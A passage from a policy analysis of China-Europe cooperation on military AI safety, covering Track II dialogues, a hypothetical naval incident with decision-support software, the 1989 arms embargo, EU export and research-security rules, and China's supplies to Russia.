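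Track II dialogues are talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, held four such dialogues on AI and international security in 2024 and 2025. In April 2026, the hosts published a short account of them, CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026).

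The participants came from think tanks, universities, international organisations and technology companies. The hosts do not name the participants or say how many there were or which European countries they came from. The hosts recommend inviting people from defence and foreign policy institutions as observers in future, which suggests that few or none attended. But CISS has access to officials, since it does research for several Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. The Geneva centre is a neutral mediator and does not represent European policy.

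The experts began by sorting the dangers and agreed on four groups:

- **Technical weaknesses.** Software can be biased or opaque. An enemy can fool it with misleading inputs, or corrupt the data it learns from, which engineers call data poisoning.
- **Human weaknesses.** Officers may trust the software too much, or have too little time to think.
- **Trouble in the field.** A system may malfunction or misread a real situation. Disinformation and deepfakes can make a tense situation worse.
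- **Strategic instability.** AI may make governments readier to use force and more suspicious of each other.

The experts then discussed two scenarios. In one, set at sea, decision-support software mistook a civilian vessel for a threat. Gaps in the training data contributed to the error, and agencies and countries had no standard way to communicate about the incident. The other, set on land, involved AI-enabled weapons in a conflict zone, and the experts asked who would be accountable if the weapons did something nobody intended. They distinguished between technical standards, which govern how engineers design a weapon, and operational policies, which govern how soldiers use it.

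The hosts write that the experts wanted to clarify accountability, "whether related to AI system/algorithm, operators, and/or decision-making oversight". This wording could refer to tracing the cause of a failure, which may well lie in an algorithm. If it means that an algorithm can bear responsibility, it conflicts with the European commitment to holding an identifiable human responsible and with the CCW's 2019 principle that states cannot transfer accountability to machines. European officials who take up this work should settle the wording early.

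The experts proposed to build confidence in stages. The two sides would first address basic technical risks, such as bias and unreliability, and explain their technical approaches so that neither misreads the other. They would also exchange more information and tell each other promptly about incidents, including technical vulnerabilities and major security risks. The order is debatable, because engineers may need years to make software reliable, whereas two navies could agree within months on how to report an accident. They would need that procedure most while the software was still unreliable.

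The experts agreed that it was necessary to "appropriately slow down AI-assisted decision-making", especially at critical stages, to leave room for human judgement. Their own armed forces may not want to follow this recommendation, because the PLA and European armies both want AI partly to make decisions faster.

The hosts say much less about disagreements. They acknowledge "differences in priorities and perspectives on certain issues" but do not say which issues. They do not mention the laws of war, human rights, bans on any weapon, Taiwan or Russia. The experts may have argued about these subjects, or avoided them to keep the talks going. Confidentiality lets people speak frankly, but European governments cannot tell from the published account which European positions the Chinese experts rejected. The hosts also call China and Europe "two major forces for global peace and stability". Many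 European governments would not accept that description of China while it maintains its ties with Russia.

### A frigate and a fishing boat

An invented case shows what the experts' ideas could change at sea. A French frigate is crossing the South China Sea at night. Its decision-support software learned mainly from European vessels and has seen few Chinese trawlers. A Chinese trawler is five nautical miles ahead with its identification transponder switched off, and a Chinese destroyer is ten miles away in roughly the same direction. The frigate and the trawler are approaching each other at a combined 20 knots, so the distance shrinks by a mile every three minutes. The captain will not let an unidentified boat come within one mile, because a boat packed with explosives could cripple the ship. The trawler will reach that limit in twelve minutes.

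Suppose France and China have agreed on three measures. A ship must notify the other side's nearest warship before it treats an unidentified vessel as hostile. Their naval headquarters have a hotline. After the software flags a threat, it must wait three minutes before it lets anyone approve an attack it recommends.

| Minute | Distance | Without an agreement | With the three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
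| 0 | 5 miles | The radar detects the trawler. The software marks it "unknown". | The same. |
| 2 | 4.3 miles | The software reports a probable drone boat, with 88% confidence. | The software makes the same mistake, but nobody can approve an attack until minute 5. An officer has to examine the boat with an infrared camera. |
| 3 | 4 miles | An officer radios the trawler in English. Nobody answers. | Nobody answers here either. The officer also notifies the destroyer, gives the trawler's position and asks whether the Chinese know the boat. |
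| 5 | 3.3 miles | The frigate aims its fire-control radar at the trawler. The destroyer detects the beam, and its own software warns of an attack on the destroyer. | The delay ends. The camera shows people on deck, and the captain keeps the fire-control radar off while waiting for an answer. |
| 7 | 2.7 miles | The destroyer aims its radar at the frigate. The frigate's software interprets this as part of a coordinated attack and raises its confidence to 96%. | The destroyer replies that the boat is a trawler with a crew of eight. |
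| 10 | 1.7 miles | The captain sees a boat that will not answer and a warship that seems ready to fire. | The frigate changes course. |
| 12 | 1 mile | The frigate fires and kills the fishermen. The destroyer's captain must decide whether a war has begun. | The trawler is no longer approaching the frigate. |

The three-minute delay makes the officer look at something other than the software's verdict. It would be little use if the officer spent it looking at the same percentage on the screen. In *AI, Space, Nuclear Risks and Arms Control* (Hegewisch, 2026), a collection of papers from a Chinese-German conference, Tobias Fella and Lucian Bumeder warn that AI will probably reduce an officer's task from weighing complex evidence to giving a series of quick yes-or-no confirmations.

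A delay can also be dangerous. A real drone boat travelling at 40 knots towards a frigate moving at 8 knots would reach the one-mile line in five minutes. If the software flagged it immediately, a three-minute delay would leave the captain two minutes to act. Navies would insist on an exception for fast boats and any boat that opens fire. The trawler was moving at only 12 knots, so the rule would still have protected its crew, but an attacker could exploit the rule by sending a slow boat.

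Notification helps most in this example because the destroyer can get information that the frigate cannot. It also prevents the second mistake, in which the Chinese software treats a radar beam aimed at the trawler as a threat to the destroyer.

The hotline would probably be too slow to save the trawler, because the people on duty ashore would need several minutes to find someone with the authority to answer. It would matter more if the frigate had fired, because Paris could tell Beijing within the first half hour that the ship had made a mistake, had stopped firing and was rescuing survivors, but only if someone in Beijing answered. In February 2023 China refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An agreement should therefore name the office that answers and include regular test calls.

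Neither side would have to hand over code, but each measure would reveal something:

- **Notification.** The French would show how far away their sensors can detect a small boat, and that they failed to identify it. The Chinese would show how closely they track their fishing fleet. The question would be awkward if the trawler belonged to China's maritime militia, which uses civilian boats to support the navy, and the destroyer might give a false answer.
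- **Hotline.** Both sides would reveal which office may speak for the navy and how quickly it can get a decision. They would reveal almost nothing about their technology.
- **Delay.** Each side could announce that it has a delay but would want to keep the length and exceptions secret, since an enemy could time an attack to fit them. The other side would then be unable to check the rule.

Talks between China and Europe could build on an existing naval code. In 2014 China, France and 19 other members of a Pacific naval forum adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which gives ships standard radio phrases and advises them not to aim fire-control radars at each other. It is voluntary and does not cover fishing boats. The signatories could add a radio phrase for asking about a vessel that a ship's software has flagged, and other European navies could adopt the code.

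This kind of agreement would be compatible with European commitments, as long as nobody treated the end of the delay as permission to fire. The French captain would still have a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that the boat was a military target.

### The proposals of June 2026

Bauer and Wu published their proposals on 1 June 2026 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Half of their ten areas for cooperation are about nuclear matters, including a smaller role for nuclear weapons in national strategies, guarantees for states that have none, and protection for nuclear power stations in wartime. Several of the ten could also cover military AI:

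- better crisis communication;
- more exchanges between academics and other experts, including younger ones;
- consultations on the risks and opportunities that new technologies bring for peace and security;
- joint support for international humanitarian law.

They also think AI could give arms control new momentum, because major powers share an interest in preventing new technologies from making nuclear weapons less safe and secure. Their inclusion of humanitarian law is useful, since the hosts of the Track II talks left it out. It shows that a Chinese and a European expert can jointly endorse it, although they do not mention human rights law. They do not say which officials should meet and when, or what the two sides should agree by a given date. They admit that some of the steps would have looked modest a few years ago.

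Fella and Bumeder are more specific in Hegewisch's collection. They suggest that governments start with a shared glossary of AI governance terms, and that they discuss AI in military exchanges and defence ministers' meetings as well as in diplomatic talks. They write mainly about nuclear command, but a glossary would also help with conventional weapons, since Europe and China mean different things by "human control".

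Stec explains why agreements with China need more detail than Bauer and Wu provide. Italy signed a vague memorandum on China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, saw little progress and left in 2023. Even exact agreements can disappoint, as with one between the EU and China that took effect in 2021. It protects 100 food and drink names from each side against imitation, but Chinese law still does not let producers bring all such cases to court. Stec advises tying cooperation to deadlines and to benchmarks that outsiders can verify, getting Beijing to announce its commitments publicly, and including clauses that suspend cooperation if China does not deliver.

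Some of the maritime measures meet these conditions better than others. Each side can tell whether a test call was answered, and a European navy could stop sending notifications if it never received a useful reply. The delay would have to depend on trust, or on each side's interest in not shooting fishermen.

### Two ideas of transparency

Three days after Bauer and Wu's article, the *Bulletin* published two articles on transparency in the same series. Francesca Giovannini, a scholar of nuclear policy, wrote "Rethinking nuclear transparency: a European model for engaging China", and Lu Yin, a Chinese military scholar, wrote "Some thoughts on the issue of transparency in building trust between China and Europe". Chinese and European officials have long meant different things by "transparency".

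In Europe, transparency usually means showing other governments what your army has and does, an idea that goes back to the Cold War. Under the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments first adopted in 1990, European states, the United States and Russia agreed to exchange figures on their forces, announce large exercises weeks ahead and accept inspections. Russia has since stopped taking part in much of this. The inspections were meant to create trust, so governments did not have to trust each other first. NATO has the same aim in its talks with the PLA. *Nuclear China in the Twenty-First Century* (Santoro 2023) quotes a NATO general who hosted military staff talks and wanted "to build reciprocal transparency".

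Chinese officials and scholars usually treat openness about intentions as the first step in transparency. They argue that explaining a policy, such as China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, is a form of transparency, and that a government can reveal more about its forces as trust grows. China never took part in the European system of inspections, and it relies on secrecy to protect an arsenal smaller than the American one.

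Fella and Bumeder describe another incentive for secrecy. A government that fears losing a conventional war may want its enemy to worry about uncontrolled escalation, and keeping AI's role in its nuclear command unclear can add to that worry. They recommend that the side with stronger conventional forces disclose some of its safeguards without waiting for an equivalent disclosure. Europeans might find this hard to accept because they have long complained that China reveals too little.

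The CISS account of the Track II talks uses "transparency" in yet another sense. The hosts list it as a challenge because AI systems are "black boxes" whose decisions nobody can explain, and because countries have different rules on data and algorithms. Engineers need to make AI decisions explainable, but that would not tell a European government anything about how the PLA uses AI. A Chinese official who sincerely promised to work on transparency could mean research into neural networks.

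Meier and Staack want China to explain the reasons for its policies. They suggest that Europeans begin with the general value of openness for preventing crises and arms races, instead of demanding figures. For military AI, the two sides could exchange procedures, which would reveal more than a statement of intentions but much less than an inspection. A navy could say who may approve an attack on a vessel that software has flagged, and what else that person must check, without saying how many ships carry the software.

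The PLA could still object that such an exchange would be unequal. Incidents between Chinese and European ships are more likely near China than near Europe, so the Chinese would reveal how they defend their own coast, while the Europeans would reveal the habits of a few visiting ships. European navies could address this objection by applying the same rules to Chinese ships in the Mediterranean, the Baltic and the Red Sea.

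### Whether Europe is better placed than the United States

Bauer and Wu argue that geopolitical competition and the sense of a direct threat have not trapped China's relations with Europe as they have its relations with the United States. Modern Diplomacy's *London and Paris Could Hold the Keys to U.S.–China Nuclear Dialogue* (2026) argues that talks with Britain and France would be less unequal for China than talks with the United States, and that the two countries could act as a bridge to Washington. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, writes in the Hoover Institution's *Nuclear Deterrence Is Changing—So Must Diplomacy* that China, France and Britain can take the lead against the spread of nuclear weapons now that the United States has stepped back.

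Some Chinese experts are also interested. After the 2026 Munich Security Conference, Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister who founded CISS, called for both sides to build strategic trust, according to China Policy's *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference*. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, wrote on the website China-US Focus that Europe increasingly connects its AI policy with technological autonomy while trying to balance this with American cooperation. Beijing may hope that talks will encourage that autonomy. European governments can accept the talks without sharing this hope, but they should expect China to present any agreement as a sign of Europe's distance from Washington.

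Sceptics object that Europe has less to offer China than the United States does. China's main military worries are American missile defence, long-range weapons, alliances in Asia and support for Taiwan, and no European government can trade these away. Xi has made promises on AI and nuclear weapons to an American president but not to any European leader. *Europe's Role in Promoting US-China Arms Control Cooperation* (2022), from the Dutch research centre HCSS, also describes a limit to what Europe can do as a go-between. It treats the ideological contest between the United States and China as a fundamental cause of their arms competition that technical cooperation cannot remove.

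Fella and Bumeder find that European states, particularly those without nuclear weapons, lack a developed way of thinking about how conventional fighting, cyberattacks and nuclear deterrence affect each other. They would have less to contribute to a detailed discussion of escalation than the United States or Russia, whose officers have studied it for decades. But Europeans know a lot about hotlines, notifications and inspections. Internationale Politik Quarterly's *Deterrence Is Now Key. But Don't Forget About Arms Control* (2026) recommends offering that expertise to partners in the Indo-Pacific, and some of it would be just as useful in talks with China.

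The record supports the sceptics on limits to weapons. China has not offered Europe any limits that it has refused the United States, and in June 2026 it was apparently willing to cancel even a digital dialogue. Europe is more likely to have an advantage in negotiating modest measures. The captain of a French frigate can ask the captain of a Chinese destroyer about a trawler without offering anything in return, because both want to avoid the same accident. Europe's smaller presence in Asia may even help, since the PLA would give up little by trying an arrangement that covered a few ships a year.

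CSDS (2026), a Brussels research centre, advises Europe to rethink how it talks to China, since Trump has pushed European concerns aside. It recommends that Europe present its commitment to rules in ways that fit China's priorities. Safety at sea would fit them well, because the people most likely to die in the hypothetical case are Chinese fishermen. The EU could propose discussing the case at the sixteenth security and defence consultations. Its delegation could include an officer from a European navy that sails in Asian waters, because the EEAS has no ships and could not promise how a captain would behave.

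## Sharing safety knowledge under the arms embargo and export controls

In the hypothetical case of the French frigate, the ship's software mistook a trawler for a drone boat because its training data included few Chinese fishing vessels. China has plenty of pictures that would help. If its navy shared them, French officers would make fewer mistakes about fishermen, but they could also identify the boats of China's maritime militia more easily. Likewise, European help in making the PLA's AI safer could also make the PLA more effective. A 1989 arms embargo, export licensing and newer checks on research partners determine what Europeans may share, and governments wrote none of these rules with AI safety in mind.

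### How a safer weapon becomes a better one

Suppose an army sends drones over a road that carries 10 military trucks and 90 civilian vehicles. The software recognises 8 trucks but also mistakes 9 civilian vehicles for trucks, so the army uses 17 drones and more than half of them hit civilian vehicles. Engineers then test the software, discover that it confuses buses with troop carriers, and retrain it. Now it recognises 9 trucks and mistakes only 1 civilian vehicle for a truck. The retraining spares 8 civilian vehicles, and it also lets the army destroy 9 trucks with 10 drones instead of about 19.

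Methods for making AI resist deception are even more awkward to share. Engineers can make image-recognition software harder to fool by training it on deliberately altered pictures. This protects civilians if an enemy tries to trick a drone into attacking a hospital, but it also defeats the decoys and camouflage that soldiers use to protect themselves.

Some measures, such as a timer that shuts a drone down after twenty minutes or a log of who approved a strike, only restrain a weapon and do not help it hit targets. But even these might make commanders more willing to use it. Chinese defence experts' doubts about AI give the PLA a reason to keep people in charge, and European advice on testing could ease those doubts.

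*China and Europe* (Bond, 2025), a policy brief for the Centre for European Reform, gives two reasons to worry about China acquiring defence-related knowledge in Europe. China is helping Russia in its war against Ukraine, and it threatens Europe's democratic partners in the Indo-Pacific. Xi Jinping also pursues "military-civil fusion", a policy meant to let the armed forces and the civilian sector benefit from each other's technology, so knowledge that a European shares with a Chinese civilian laboratory may reach the armed forces.

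But refusing all help leaves the PLA somewhat more likely to shoot at the wrong ship, as well as somewhat less effective. Which of these effects matters more depends on what the Europeans would share.

### One clause from 1989

The leaders of the European Community's twelve members met in Madrid in late June 1989, three weeks after Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. In their declaration on China, they announced an interruption of "military cooperation" and "an embargo on trade in arms". The embargo consists entirely of this announcement, which included no list of weapons, set no end date and gave nobody the job of checking compliance.

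The EU's later arms embargoes rest on Council decisions that bind every member state. The Madrid text is only a political declaration, because the EU's common foreign policy did not yet exist, and each government has interpreted it for itself. British ministers told Parliament in the 1990s that they would refuse exports of weapons, ammunition, military aircraft, warships and anything likely to be used for internal repression, so radar and other electronics could still be exported. *Western Arms Exports to China* (2015), a SIPRI report by Bräuner, Bromley and Duchâtel, describes how French helicopter designs and German diesel engines for submarines reached the PLA while the embargo was in force.

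France and Germany tried to end the EU arms embargo on China. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder supported lifting it during a visit to Beijing in December 2003, and President Jacques Chirac agreed. A year later, EU leaders declared the political will to work towards lifting it. They planned to rely instead on a stricter version of the EU's code of conduct on arms exports, and said that sales to China should not increase in quantity or quality. China regarded the embargo as an insulting relic that grouped it with Myanmar and Zimbabwe.

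The plan to lift the embargo failed within months. In February 2005 the US House of Representatives condemned it by 411 votes to 3, and members of Congress threatened to restrict defence trade with Europe. In March China passed its Anti-Secession Law, which authorises "non-peaceful means" against Taiwan. The British government had been willing to go along with the plan, but said the law had made it politically harder. Angela Merkel, who replaced Schröder that November, opposed lifting the embargo, and nobody has come close to doing so since. Although the embargo is weak in law, any change would need the agreement of all 27 governments, which makes it politically very hard to remove.

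The part of the clause on military cooperation bears more directly on safety talks, but governments have treated it as having no force. Ships of the EU's anti-piracy mission exercised with the Chinese navy off Djibouti in 2018, and a Chinese general attends the EU's security consultations. If a joint exercise is compatible with the embargo, a discussion of how officers should supervise software surely is too. The clause also doesn't stop private individuals from working with the Chinese military. In October 2022 the British government warned that China had recruited up to 30 former British military pilots to train the PLA, and it had to promise new legislation because it had no clear power to stop them.

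### What needs a licence

The binding rules are in a Common Position that the EU adopted in 2008. It requires member states to assess every export of military goods against eight criteria, including human rights, respect for humanitarian law and the risk that the buyer will pass the goods on. The EU's military list covers hardware, technical knowledge and software, including software specially designed for military use to model, simulate or evaluate weapon systems. A program written by a European army to test whether its drones confuse buses with troop carriers would therefore need an export licence, and no government would be likely to grant one for the PLA.

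Civilian products come under Regulation 2021/821, the EU's dual-use regulation. For example, a Dutch company might sell software that tests whether a car's cameras recognise pedestrians in fog, and a PLA research institute might want to buy it to test drones.

The company must first check whether its product is in the regulation's annex, a technical list that the European Commission expanded in November 2025 to include quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips. AI software as such is not on the list, and ordinary testing software probably isn't either, so the company probably needs no licence on that ground.

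On a literal reading, Article 4, the EU's main safeguard against military use of unlisted goods, does not apply to China. It requires a licence for such goods if the exporter knows, or the authorities have told it, that the buyer will put them to military use in a country under an arms embargo. Using test equipment to develop a weapon counts as military use, which seems to cover the PLA institute. But the regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a decision or common position of the Council, by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or by the UN Security Council, and the Madrid declaration is none of these.

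Article 9 lets a national government fill the gap by requiring a licence for an unlisted product on grounds of public security or human rights. The Dutch authorities could stop the sale in this way, but another member state might not. The United Kingdom had the same problem after leaving the EU and solved it in May 2022 by adding China to the countries covered by its own clause on military use. Although British and EU laws differ, *Building UK-EU bridges* (Bond, 2023) lists control of military and dual-use exports to China among the subjects on which their aims are identical or very similar.

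A conversation can also require a licence, because the regulation's definition of technical assistance includes advice, training and help with testing, even by telephone. The licence requirement applies only to assistance with listed items.

The two exemptions that matter most for safety work cover information in the public domain, which people may pass on freely (copyright does not count as a restriction), and basic scientific research with no specific practical aim. A European engineer therefore needs no licence to share a published article on testing neural networks with a Chinese colonel. It is less clear whether the engineer may publish information in order to free it from control. In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before publishing work on making bird flu spread between mammals. A court upheld the demand, but an appeal court set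 the judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether such publication needs a licence.

### Checks on research partners

Export rules regulate particular transfers, whereas research security concerns whom universities work with. In May 2024 the Council of the EU recommended that governments help universities assess the risk that knowledge will end up with foreign armed forces or intelligence services. The recommendation is non-binding and "country-agnostic", so universities are supposed to ask the same questions about every partner.

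The EU attaches firmer conditions to its own research funding. Since 2023 it has excluded organisations established in China from the part of Horizon Europe closest to the market, and the programme for 2026 and 2027 extended the exclusion to research in several sensitive fields, including AI. In October 2025 the Commission also announced a centre of expertise on research security and a shared platform for checking partners. China is named in the exclusions, so the policy as a whole is not really country-agnostic.

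Journalists and researchers prompted many of these measures by counting joint publications. In *Picking Flowers, Making Honey* (2018), Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) found 95 papers from 2007 that PLA scientists had written with foreign colleagues, and 734 from 2017. He estimated that the PLA had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers abroad in about a decade. Some claimed to work for institutes that did not exist, to hide that they were officers.

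In May 2022, the Dutch outlet Follow the Money and newsrooms in several other countries published the largest European investigation. They searched about 353,000 papers that European and Chinese researchers had written together since 2000 and found 2,994 with authors from institutions linked to the Chinese military. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers directly to the Central Military Commission, contributed to 2,210 of them.

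That is under 1% of the joint papers, which may mean that the problem is small or that the investigators used a narrow definition. Seven Chinese universities, known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence", belong to a civilian ministry but do a great deal of weapons research, and a count that included all their work would be much higher. The count also misses authors who conceal their employer. But the method counts a paper on abstract mathematics the same as one on missile guidance, and it cannot show whether the PLA learned anything it could not have read in a journal.

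The papers on AI illustrate the difficulty. *Deep Learning for Visual Understanding* (2016), by computer scientists at Leiden University and NUDT, reviews image recognition. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2020), by researchers at NUDT and the University of Oulu in Finland, among others, is a similar survey. Neither is about weapons, and anyone can read them. But a drone that hunts vehicles has to detect objects, and a PLA researcher who spends years in a good European laboratory learns things that are not in the published article, such as which methods failed and how to set up a test properly. The skills researchers take home are probably a bigger transfer than the papers, and nobody has found a way to count them.

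Some projects had closer links to weapons. According to the *Guardian*, Imperial College London agreed in 2019 to set up a £3 million centre with the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute, which has developed an armed drone boat. The centre was to do civilian research in areas including computer vision. Imperial ended the arrangement in 2021.

Governments have reacted unevenly:

- **The United Kingdom** extended its security vetting of foreign students to advanced conventional weapons technology in 2020, and to visiting researchers the year after. In July 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision sensor for robots and drones to a Beijing company.
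- **The Netherlands** opened an advice desk for universities in 2022. In 2025 it published a draft law under which the government would screen foreign researchers before they get access to sensitive knowledge.
- **Germany** has left most decisions to the universities. One of them, in Erlangen and Nuremberg, stopped taking researchers in 2023 whose only income was a Chinese state scholarship.

Under these rules, a joint project with NUDT to make image recognition more reliable would now be hard to start in much of Europe, even if it aimed to protect civilians. This restriction is probably right, because open publication would help civilians almost as much.

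### China's case against the controls

Chinese diplomats regard such restrictions as discrimination by countries that want to keep their lead. In 2021 they took the complaint to the UN General Assembly in a draft resolution on the peaceful use of science and technology. *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021) reports that it was the first arms-control text China had proposed at the UN in thirty years. *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1* (United Nations) records that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it "narrowly", with 75 votes in favour.

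The Assembly adopted the resolution for the fourth time on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. In *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, a Xinhua report, Wan and Cao (2026) quote the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who connected the resolution with AI. Guo said that the technology gap between rich and poor countries was widening, and that abusing export controls to build a "science and technology iron curtain" had no popular support. According to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), another spokesperson said after the earlier committee vote that the resolution urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. The spokesperson also called carrying it out a priority of China's Global Security Initiative.

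The ministry called the latest majority large without giving figures. The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) records 102 states in favour, 53 against and 25 abstaining in the previous committee vote. All 27 EU members voted against, including Hungary, often China's closest friend in the EU, and Austria and Ireland, which side with non-aligned countries on nuclear disarmament. The United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine also voted against, and Serbia abstained. The General Assembly adopted the text that December by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions.

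China has broad support, but it is less firm than the total vote suggests. The most contested paragraph noted "with concern the undue and increasing restrictions on exports" to developing countries. Only 87 states supported that paragraph when the committee voted on it separately. Brazil and Singapore abstained on the paragraph but voted for the resolution. India voted against the paragraph and abstained on the resolution.

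EU diplomats have argued that export controls make peaceful trade possible, because a supplier who trusts the buyer's purpose is readier to sell. They see the resolution as an attack on groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls. (China belongs to that one but not to most of the others.)

Some of China's complaint is fair. A Chinese student with no connection to the PLA can lose a place because of their nationality, and a rule that excludes all organisations in China from an AI project applies regardless of what each one does. Military-civil fusion explains the suspicion, but it can also justify almost any refusal.

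The resolution, however, gives China only a weak argument for sharing military safety methods. The 2024 text claims a right to exchange technology "for peaceful purposes", which does not cover testing a PLA drone. It does not mention AI, and it leaves states free to keep restrictions that are compatible with their treaty obligations. In an October 2025 statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs treated military AI separately, setting out its principles for it before turning to the right to peaceful uses.

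China itself also treats civilian and military buyers differently. Under rules it announced on 9 October 2025, foreign companies would need a licence to export magnets containing as little as 0.1% of Chinese rare earths, and Bond notes that China would presumptively refuse licences for military users. China suspended the rules for a year the following month, after a truce with the United States. The rules still make it hard for Beijing to argue that refusing technology to a foreign army is illegitimate in itself. European negotiators should expect China to raise export controls in any talks on military AI, as it did in its 2021 position paper, but they have good reason to treat chips and safety separately.

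### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, which are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly from fear that an allied soldier or a terrorist might seize one. American officials realised that they would also be safer if Soviet weapons had such locks. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, hoping that Soviet officials would take note. He explained what the locks were for but not how to build them.

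The Americans secretly went further with France. From the 1970s, according to a 1989 account by the political scientist Richard Ullman, French scientists described their plans and American scientists told them when they were on the wrong track. The help extended to warhead safety. This "negative guidance" let the Americans steer French work without handing over designs, though they had to trust the French with many hints.

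China asked for information about locks on nuclear weapons in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused because it thought the answer would reveal too much about how American warheads work. The early locks were fairly simple devices fitted to a weapon, but later ones were built so deep inside it that explaining them would also reveal the weapon's design. American and Chinese laboratories worked together for a few years on guarding and counting nuclear material, until accusations of Chinese espionage ended the programme in the late 1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration considered giving locks to Pakistan. Its lawyers saw a conflict with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Pakistani officers suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch. Pakistan received training and equipment for guarding its sites instead.

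Jeffrey Ding compares such episodes in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and finds that the outcomes depended largely on how complex the technology was. A government can explain a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a complicated device requires engineers from both countries to spend a long time together, and they usually learn more than their governments intended.

Military AI has the same division between ideas and devices. Requiring a drone to wait for a signed approval is an idea, like the lock in McNaughton's speech. Showing the PLA how a European drone enforces this requirement, and how European testers tried to get round it, would reveal a good deal about the drone. The comparison with nuclear locks understates the risk of AI in one respect, because a lock does not make a nuclear explosion any larger, whereas the retrained software in the truck example destroyed more trucks. But nuclear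 locks carried a risk too. China has traditionally stored most warheads apart from its missiles, and a government that trusts its locks can keep more weapons ready to fire.

### Five kinds of exchange

The proposals from the Track II talks range from explaining technical approaches to reporting incidents, and they carry very different risks:

| What Europe might share | What the PLA could gain | What the European rules appear to allow |
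|---|---|---|
| **Definitions and policies**, such as who must approve a strike | Very little, unless the policy gives away exact delays or exceptions | Allowed, if the government has not classified the text. |
| **Incident reports**, such as "our software mistook a trawler for a drone boat" | Some knowledge of European weaknesses | Allowed for a bare description. Technical details of a weapon need a licence. |
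| **Test standards**, such as how many fog images a test must include | A better way to find its own faults | Allowed if public. Standards written for a particular weapon need a licence. |
| **Test data**, such as infrared pictures of vehicles | More accurate targeting, and clues to what European sensors see | Military data needs a licence. Unlisted civilian data falls into the gap in Article 4. |
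| **Code**, such as a program that makes software harder to fool | A direct improvement to its weapons | Military code needs a licence. Published civilian code is free to all. |

Europeans should start by sharing definitions and policies, which the law hardly restricts. Incident reports are nearly as easy to share if both sides agree in advance on a short form that records what happened, where, what the operator saw, and whether a person or the software made the mistake. Such a form keeps engineers from explaining how the sensor works.

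Test standards are the hardest to judge, because a good general standard would make the PLA's weapons more effective as well as safer for people nearby. But Chinese and European experts already write civilian standards together in the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which has published methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Withholding knowledge that the PLA's suppliers can buy online would achieve nothing. Europeans could reasonably offer standards for measures that only restrain a weapon, such as how to check that a drone shuts down at its time limit, and leave accuracy to the published literature.

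Europe should not share test data or code with China. The legal gap over unlisted civilian data makes this more urgent, because a company could now sell the PLA a large set of labelled street pictures without clearly breaking EU law. Governments could close the gap by restating the 1989 embargo as a Council decision, which would need unanimity, or by naming China in their national rules, as Britain did. Closing it would also help the talks, because officials could discuss policies and incidents more freely if they knew the law reliably covered everything else.

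The discussion so far assumes that Europe has safety knowledge that China wants, which is increasingly doubtful. Bond cites an ASPI ranking of high-impact research in 64 technologies, in which China led in 56 and the EU in two. Europeans used to fear that China would steal their technology, but Bond sees a growing danger that China will withhold its own, including sensors and batteries for advanced defence equipment. Chinese engineers may well know more than European ones about how small drones fail. European armies could therefore learn at least as much as the PLA from an exchange of incident reports, and the objections might come from Beijing.

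## Human rights and China's support for Russia's war

European officials who exchanged incident reports with the PLA would be dealing with a country whose companies supply parts for the Russian drones that hit Ukrainian cities, and whose police have used software to pick people for detention in Xinjiang. The EU has imposed sanctions over both. These issues also affect how far Europe could rely on China's agreement to a phrase such as "ethical use", and how much criticism a European government would face at home for seeking that agreement.

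### What China sells to Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and others banned exports to Russia of goods its arms industry needs. Their common list of high-priority goods has 50 entries, including chips, navigation equipment, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. China did not join the ban. *Behind the Scenes* (Sher, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, calculated that China's share of Russia's imports of these goods rose from 32% in 2021 to 89% in 2023, which matches the "nearly 90%" that Brookings and others quote.

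Russia no longer publishes detailed trade statistics, so researchers add up what other countries report exporting to it and calculate China's share. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) explains why that share is uncertain. The total leaves out countries that publish no data, which makes China's share look larger. One of them is the United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of the goods covered by the tracker in 2023. Exporters also have reason to hide sales that could bring sanctions on them, and some of the goods that arrive from Hong Kong are probably Western-made.

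Estimates of China's share differ. Kyiv School of Economics' *China Supplied 76% of Russia’s Battlefield Goods in 2023* (2025) gives a much lower figure than Sher for the same year. In a later edition of the tracker, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) put the share at about 75%, counting Hong Kong separately. The Moscow Times' *China Now Supplies 90% of Russia’s Sanctioned Tech Imports* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed people familiar with official statistics, which outsiders cannot check.

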